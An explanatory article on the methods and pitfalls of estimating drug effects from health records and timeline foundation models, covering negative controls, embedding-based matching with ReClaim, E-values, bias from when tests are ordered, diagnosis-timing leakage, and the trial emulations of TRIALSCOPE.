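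*Objective study validity diagnostics* (Conover, Ryan and colleagues, 2025) measured EASE across 11,716 analyses that compared blood pressure drugs and found a value of 0.38, a typical error of about 46%. Only 13.9% of the analyses met thresholds set in advance, and among those EASE was zero. Some studies now use such checks to decide which results to report. For example, *Semaglutide and Nonarteritic Anterior Ischemic Optic Neuropathy* examined whether semaglutide, a diabetes drug, can damage the optic nerve. Only eight of its 14 databases passed the checks for comparing semaglutide with other drugs.

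This test takes little extra computation with a timeline model, because the rollouts used to count deaths also contain simulated diagnoses such as earwax and ingrown toenails. If forcing one drug instead of another changes the rate of ingrown toenails, the model has probably learned a difference between the patients who get the two drugs. If the rate does not change, the model may have adjusted well, or it may have learned too little about rare diagnoses to link them to any drug. Testing a few well-established side effects too would help tell these two explanations apart, because a model that had learned too little would miss those as well. FlatASCEND's comparison of statins and glucose was an informal test for hidden bias with a single control.

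### A model that improves the matching

Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Foundation Models to Unlock Real-World Evidence from Nationwide Medical Claims*, used negative controls to test a timeline model, ReClaim, in a role other than simulation. They trained ReClaim on 43.8 billion events from the insurance claims of more than 200 million Americans. It predicts diagnoses, procedures, drugs and costs month by month.

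Ma and colleagues tested whether three classes of diabetes drug (GLP-1 drugs such as semaglutide, SGLT-2 inhibitors and DPP-4 inhibitors) differ in their effects on depression and other psychiatric conditions. From a million people held out of training, they selected 7,246 adults with type 2 diabetes who had started a drug from one of these classes. For each pair of classes, they estimated every patient's propensity score, the probability of getting a drug from one class rather than the other given the patient's history. They then paired users of one class with users of the other who had similar scores.

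They calculated the score in three ways. The conventional version used age, sex, medical conditions and types of medication from the year before the first prescription. The other two added an embedding, the list of numbers a model uses to summarise a patient's history. One embedding came from ReClaim and the other from a version of Delphi-2M that they trained on the same claims. The table gives EASE after matching.

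| Comparison | Conventional variables | With Delphi's embedding | With ReClaim's embedding |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLP-1 drugs and DPP-4 inhibitors | 0.16 | 0.15 | 0.04 |
| GLP-1 drugs and SGLT-2 inhibitors | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.01 |
| SGLT-2 and DPP-4 inhibitors | 0.16 | 0.19 | 0.08 |

In the first comparison, the typical error fell from about 17% to 4%. Delphi's embedding hardly helped, probably because it summarises only demographics and diagnoses, which the conventional variables already cover. ReClaim's embedding also reflects procedures, spending and how often people see a doctor, which are plausible signs of general health and access to care.

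The model improves a conventional analysis here, and all the outcomes come from real patients who took the drugs. This is much safer than inserting a drug entry into a record and counting simulated outcomes, because a useless embedding leaves the conventional analysis roughly unchanged, as Delphi's did, while a poor simulation can get the direction of a drug's effect wrong.

Better matching left fewer patients to compare. For GLP-1 drugs and DPP-4 inhibitors, the number of pairs fell from 1,115 to 927 with ReClaim's embedding. Some of the reduction in bias may therefore come from dropping patients who were hard to match. The three comparisons also share patients and controls, so their results aren't independent.

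### What negative controls miss

One of Ma and colleagues' results shows that a low EASE doesn't guarantee an unbiased answer. After matching with ReClaim's embedding, 5 of 927 patients on GLP-1 drugs had a diagnosis of schizophrenia or another psychotic disorder, compared with 19 of 927 on DPP-4 inhibitors. The rate ratio was 0.26 (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.70), and calibration changed it only to 0.25. The difference probably arose because doctors prescribe GLP-1 drugs less often to people who have such an illness or its early signs, not because the drugs prevent three-quarters of cases. The negative controls include hammer toe, earwax and ankle sprains, which probably have little to do with that prescribing habit, so they can't reveal it.

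*Negative Controls and How to Use Them* states that the same hidden confounding must affect both the negative control and the outcome of interest. It advises researchers to list the common causes that concern them, and the direction of bias they expect, before choosing controls. Controls that suit a comparison of deaths may be useless for a comparison of psychiatric diagnoses.

A control may also fail because the drug affects it. Ma and colleagues' list of about 90 candidates includes nicotine dependence, opioid abuse and cannabis abuse, even though researchers suspect that GLP-1 drugs reduce cravings. It also includes cachexia, a wasting condition, even though these drugs cause weight loss. If a drug changes a control, calibration treats part of the drug's true effect as bias.

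Even a well-chosen control can miss hidden confounding or falsely suggest it. *Negative controls*, a paper on the method's caveats, points out that opposing biases can cancel. Suppose one hidden factor raises the apparent rate of earwax by 25% and another lowers it by 20%. The combined ratio is 1.25 × 0.8 = 1, so the control shows no difference, although both factors might raise the apparent risk of death. A control can also show a difference because of measurement error or the way researchers selected patients, even if the main comparison has no hidden confounding.

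### How strong a hidden cause would have to be

Sensitivity analysis estimates how strong a possible hidden cause would have to be to explain an observed association. *Sensitivity Analysis on Odds Ratios* (Leppälä, 2023) traces the argument to a 1959 paper by Jerome Cornfield and colleagues. The statistician Ronald Fisher had suggested that some inborn trait might cause people both to smoke and to get lung cancer. Cornfield's team showed that such a trait could explain the link only if it was at least as strongly associated with both smoking and cancer as smoking was with cancer.

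Peng Ding and Tyler VanderWeele later found a sharper limit. Suppose that a hidden factor is a times as common in treated patients as in untreated ones, and that it multiplies the risk of the outcome by b. If the drug does nothing, the largest risk ratio that the factor can create is

(a × b) / (a + b − 1)

VanderWeele, in *Sensitivity Analysis in Observational Research*, turns this into a single number, the E-value. It is the smallest strength that both associations would need to have, beyond everything the analysis adjusted for, to explain away the result completely. Setting a and b equal and solving for them gives, for a risk ratio RR above 1,

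E-value = RR + √(RR × (RR − 1))

For a risk ratio of 1.5, the E-value is 1.5 + √0.75, or about 2.4. A hidden factor that was 2.4 times as common among treated patients and multiplied the risk of the outcome by 2.4 could produce the whole association. For a risk ratio of 10, the E-value is 19.5. If the risk ratio is below 1, the researcher inverts it first.

A researcher can calculate an E-value for a simulated drug effect from the ratio of the two simulated risks. If 12% of rollouts end in death with a steroid and 8% without it, the ratio is 1.5 and the E-value is about 2.4. The confidence interval needs its own E-value, calculated from the limit nearest to no effect. If the interval runs from 1.1 to 2.0, that E-value is only 1.4. The width of the interval has to reflect the number of patients, not the number of rollouts.

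An E-value does not show how likely such a hidden factor is. In the invented hospital, the drug appears to multiply the risk of death by 1.62, which gives an E-value of 2.6. Severe illness there is five times as common among treated patients and multiplies the risk of death by four to six, so both associations are well above 2.6. Doctors choose treatments largely by how ill a patient looks, so an E-value of 2.4 is weak reassurance in a hospital. The two associations also needn't be equal. A factor that raises the risk of death tenfold could explain a ratio of 1.5 even if it were only 1.6 times as common among treated patients.

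The E-value suits a simulation less well than a conventional study, for two reasons. A timeline model may ignore or blur recorded information, for example by putting test results into coarse bins, so "hidden" factors have to include recorded facts that the model failed to use. And in a plan with ten daily decisions, a hidden factor can influence the doctors at each one, whereas the E-value formula covers only one comparison. Negative controls can detect some of the errors that the E-value leaves out, so the two checks work best together.

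### Tests ordered because someone is worried

The existence of an entry in a health record is itself evidence about the patient. *Biases in electronic health record data* (Agniel, Kohane and Weber, 2018) covered 669,452 patients at two Boston hospitals and 272 kinds of laboratory test. For 233 of the tests, simply having had the test was associated with whether the patient was alive three years later. For most of these tests, patients who had the test were less likely to survive, but for 22, including cholesterol tests from routine check-ups, they were more likely to.

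Agniel and colleagues also compared how well a test's result and its timing (the hour, the day of the week and the gap since the previous test) predicted survival. For 174 tests, the result, the timing or both improved on a prediction from age, sex and race. Timing predicted survival better than the result did for 118 of these tests.

The time of day of a blood test can help predict survival. Among patients with a normal white blood cell count from a test at 4 a.m., 85.4% survived three years. Among those tested at 4 p.m., 93.0% survived if the count was abnormally low and 91.4% if it was abnormally high. Doctors rarely order blood tests in the middle of the night unless they think a patient is seriously ill. These figures come from deliberately simple models and data from 2005 and 2006, so they don't show how much timing would add to a modern forecast. Some test results also vary naturally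 over the day. But a timeline model receives the gaps between entries, so it can learn the link between test time and survival.

Creatinine and CRP were both among the tests whose timing predicted better than their results. A researcher who adds a CRP result to a record that has none therefore also makes it appear that a doctor was worried enough to measure CRP. In an invented example, a model forecasts the following risks of death for the same patient.

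| CRP entry in the record | Forecast risk of death |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| 5 mg/L, a normal result | 6% |
| 190 mg/L | 12% |

Adding the high result raises the risk by eight points, but two of those come from the test being ordered. The better baseline is a record with a normal result at the same hour, which gives a difference of six points. Changing a recorded value, as Akagi and colleagues did, avoids this problem because the record still shows that the test was ordered. Deleting a CRP entry to simulate a lower value does not, because it also removes the evidence that a doctor was concerned.

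The type of CRP test also matters, because doctors often use the high-sensitivity version to assess heart risk in people who feel well. In the Boston data, the value of that test predicted survival better than its timing did, and patients who had it were more likely to survive. Adding an entry with that test's code could therefore lower simulated mortality, even if the result were somewhat raised.

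A long record can make a patient look sicker, as a single test can. In *Hidden in plain sight*, Rusanov, Weiskopf and colleagues (2014) studied the records of 10,000 patients who had anaesthesia. On the anaesthetists' scale of physical health, patients in class 4 had five times as many days with laboratory results as those in class 1, the healthiest, and nearly seven times as many days with drug orders. A researcher who inserts several entries to make an edit more coherent may make the patient look sicker just because the record has more entries.

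Simulations of monitoring plans are especially vulnerable to hidden bias. If a researcher forces a CRP test every six hours to study closer monitoring, the model will forecast outcomes for the kind of patient whose doctors test that often. These patients are usually sicker, so closer monitoring may appear to raise mortality. Ordinary rollouts don't have this problem, because the model generates frequent testing only as often as it occurs among similar patients.

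### When something happened and when anyone knew

A record can also show information earlier than it was available for decisions. *Information Set Emulation* (Fujita and Hattori, 2026) distinguishes four times for each entry: when the clinical event happened, when someone measured it, when someone recorded it and when the information became available for decisions. A timeline usually keeps only one of these times.

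In *EHR2Trace*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2026) built software that converts hospital records into patient histories and stores the time of each event separately from the time its result became available. In one record from MIMIC-IV, staff took blood for a thyroid test 40 hours after admission, and the result arrived at hour 48. A history cut at hour 44 should leave the result out, but a program that sorts entries by the time of the blood sample would include it. In another record, results from a lung-fluid sample arrived about two months after the sample.

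Diagnoses are a worse problem than test results, because hospitals often assign them to the whole admission without individual times. Yang and colleagues measured this problem in 131,007 patients who stayed at least three days. A simple model used information from the first six hours to predict which patients would die by the day after discharge.

| Diagnoses in training | Diagnoses in testing | AUC |
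|---|---|---|
| Only those available by hour six | Only those available by hour six | 0.829 |
| All, moved back to admission | All, moved back to admission | 0.965 |
| All, moved back to admission | Only those available by hour six | 0.642 |

The second model appears far better than the first because it relies on diagnoses that nobody could have known at hour six. Under realistic conditions it performs much worse. Sorting test results by sample time did much less harm, with a difference of at most 0.012 in the realistic evaluation.

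In a what-if simulation, the same error can hide a drug's effect. Suppose a drug raises the risk of kidney failure during the stay from 5% to 15%, and that 40% of patients with kidney failure die, compared with 5% of the rest. The drug then raises the overall risk of death from 6.75% to 10.25%. If the conversion software moves every kidney failure diagnosis back to admission, before the drug is given, the death rate is the same with or without the drug within each group: 40% among patients with the diagnosis and 5% among the others. When a researcher forces the drug after a fixed history, the model therefore simulates no harm.

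What a patient's history should include depends on the question. For a forecast, it should contain only what was available at the time. For estimating a drug's effect, Fujita and Hattori allow a measurement of the patient's condition before treatment even if the result came later, because the drug can't have changed it. They exclude anything that might reflect the treatment or the outcome, such as a description of frailty in a discharge summary. They have tested their method only on artificial data.

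Drug entries are similarly ambiguous, because a doctor may order a drug that the pharmacy never supplies or the nurse never gives. Yang and colleagues' software stores orders, dispensing and administration as different kinds of event, and marks doses that nobody gave. If a timeline uses one entry for all three, forcing that entry simulates a mixture of treated and untreated patients, which violates the consistency assumption.

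### Writing the prompt as a trial protocol

Target trial emulation already provides much of this discipline, and researchers can write the same kind of protocol for a what-if prompt, such as a question about steroids for pneumonia.

| Part of the protocol | Example | In the simulation |
|---|---|---|
| Eligibility | Adults with pneumonia who need oxygen and have had no steroid in the past month | Use only records that meet every criterion |
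| Start of follow-up | The first hour in which a patient meets the criteria | Cut each history there and remove entries that reveal later events |
| Strategies compared | A steroid every day for five days, or none for five days | Force or block the steroid entries and let the model generate other care |
| Outcome | Death within 28 days | Continue every rollout to day 28 or death |
| Analysis | Difference in average risk among all eligible patients | Calculate one difference per patient, then average |

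The protocol makes it harder to choose flattering settings after seeing the results. It also makes the question specific. "What if she had a steroid?" leaves out the dose, duration and starting time, and each choice could give a different answer. Ma and colleagues followed such a protocol for the diabetes drugs. They excluded people with type 1 diabetes or kidney failure, counted time from the first prescription, and took each patient's history from the year before it.

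A protocol can remove errors in timing and selection, but it can't randomize patients as a real trial does, so the comparison still depends on exchangeability.

### Emulating cancer trials from clinical notes

*TRIALSCOPE* (González, Ueno and colleagues, 2023) automated much of this process for cancer. It uses language models and other software to extract facts from the notes of about a million cancer patients in an American hospital network. It then selects patients who meet a trial's entry criteria and compares the drugs after weighting patients by their probability of treatment. It does not generate patient futures entry by entry.

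They emulated 11 lung cancer trials, nine of which had published results to compare with. The table gives hazard ratios for six of them. A value below 1 means that patients on the tested drug died at a lower rate.

| Trial | Published result | Emulated with entry criteria | Emulated without them |
|---|---|---|---|
| FLAURA | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| KEYNOTE-010 | 0.71 | 0.70 | 0.89 |
| CheckMate 078 | 0.68 | 0.70 | 1.04 |
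| CheckMate 057 | 0.73 | 0.80 | 1.04 |
| CheckMate 017 | 0.59 | 0.71 | 1.03 |
| KEYNOTE-024 | 0.63 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

With the entry criteria applied, González and colleagues found all nine results statistically equivalent to the published ones, though they call the evidence for KEYNOTE-024 weaker. In that trial the drug cut the death rate by 37%, while the emulation found a 10% cut that could be due to chance. The intervals are wide enough that even results this different count as equivalent. Most of the other estimates are close to the published ones, though, which is a good result for largely automatic extraction.

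Without the entry criteria, the benefit disappeared in all three CheckMate trials. The drug may work less well in patients the trials excluded, or the wider groups may differ more in ways the weighting missed. In either case, a timeline model that simulates a drug in everyone with the right diagnosis is not estimating the trial's result, even if it has learned the records perfectly.

For trials without a published result, González and colleagues propose five checks. The first two test whether recorded characteristics are balanced after weighting and whether enough patients could have received either drug. The third shuffles the treatment labels, which should remove any effect. The last two add a random variable to the model and rerun the analysis on smaller samples, neither of which should change the average result. An emulation of EMPHASIS, a trial that had stopped for lack of patients,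 passed all five checks and gave a hazard ratio of 0.76.

These checks would detect an unstable analysis but not a hidden confounder. In the invented hospital, the recorded characteristics are balanced, doctors often use both options, and shuffling the labels would remove the drug's apparent harm whether or not that harm was real. Adding random noise or using smaller samples wouldn't change the average result either.

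Issa Dahabreh, Robert Yeh and Piersilvio De Bartolomeis used TRIALSCOPE in an editorial as an example of how AI can support trial emulation, according to the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *New Publication in NEJM AI*. But they also wrote that its simulations did not do enough to address "confounding by unmeasured variables", even with the validation steps, according to RAPS, a society for regulatory professionals. González and colleagues acknowledge that such confounding can be a limitation.

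Automatic extraction can reduce the problem by capturing more of what doctors knew. In TRIALSCOPE, every score for how well a patient copes with daily life came from free text, and these scores strongly influence doctors' choice of cancer treatment. But extraction can't recover impressions that nobody wrote down. None of the five checks is a negative control, so the next step for a system like this would be to compare the rates of ingrown toenails and earwax in the two emulated groups.
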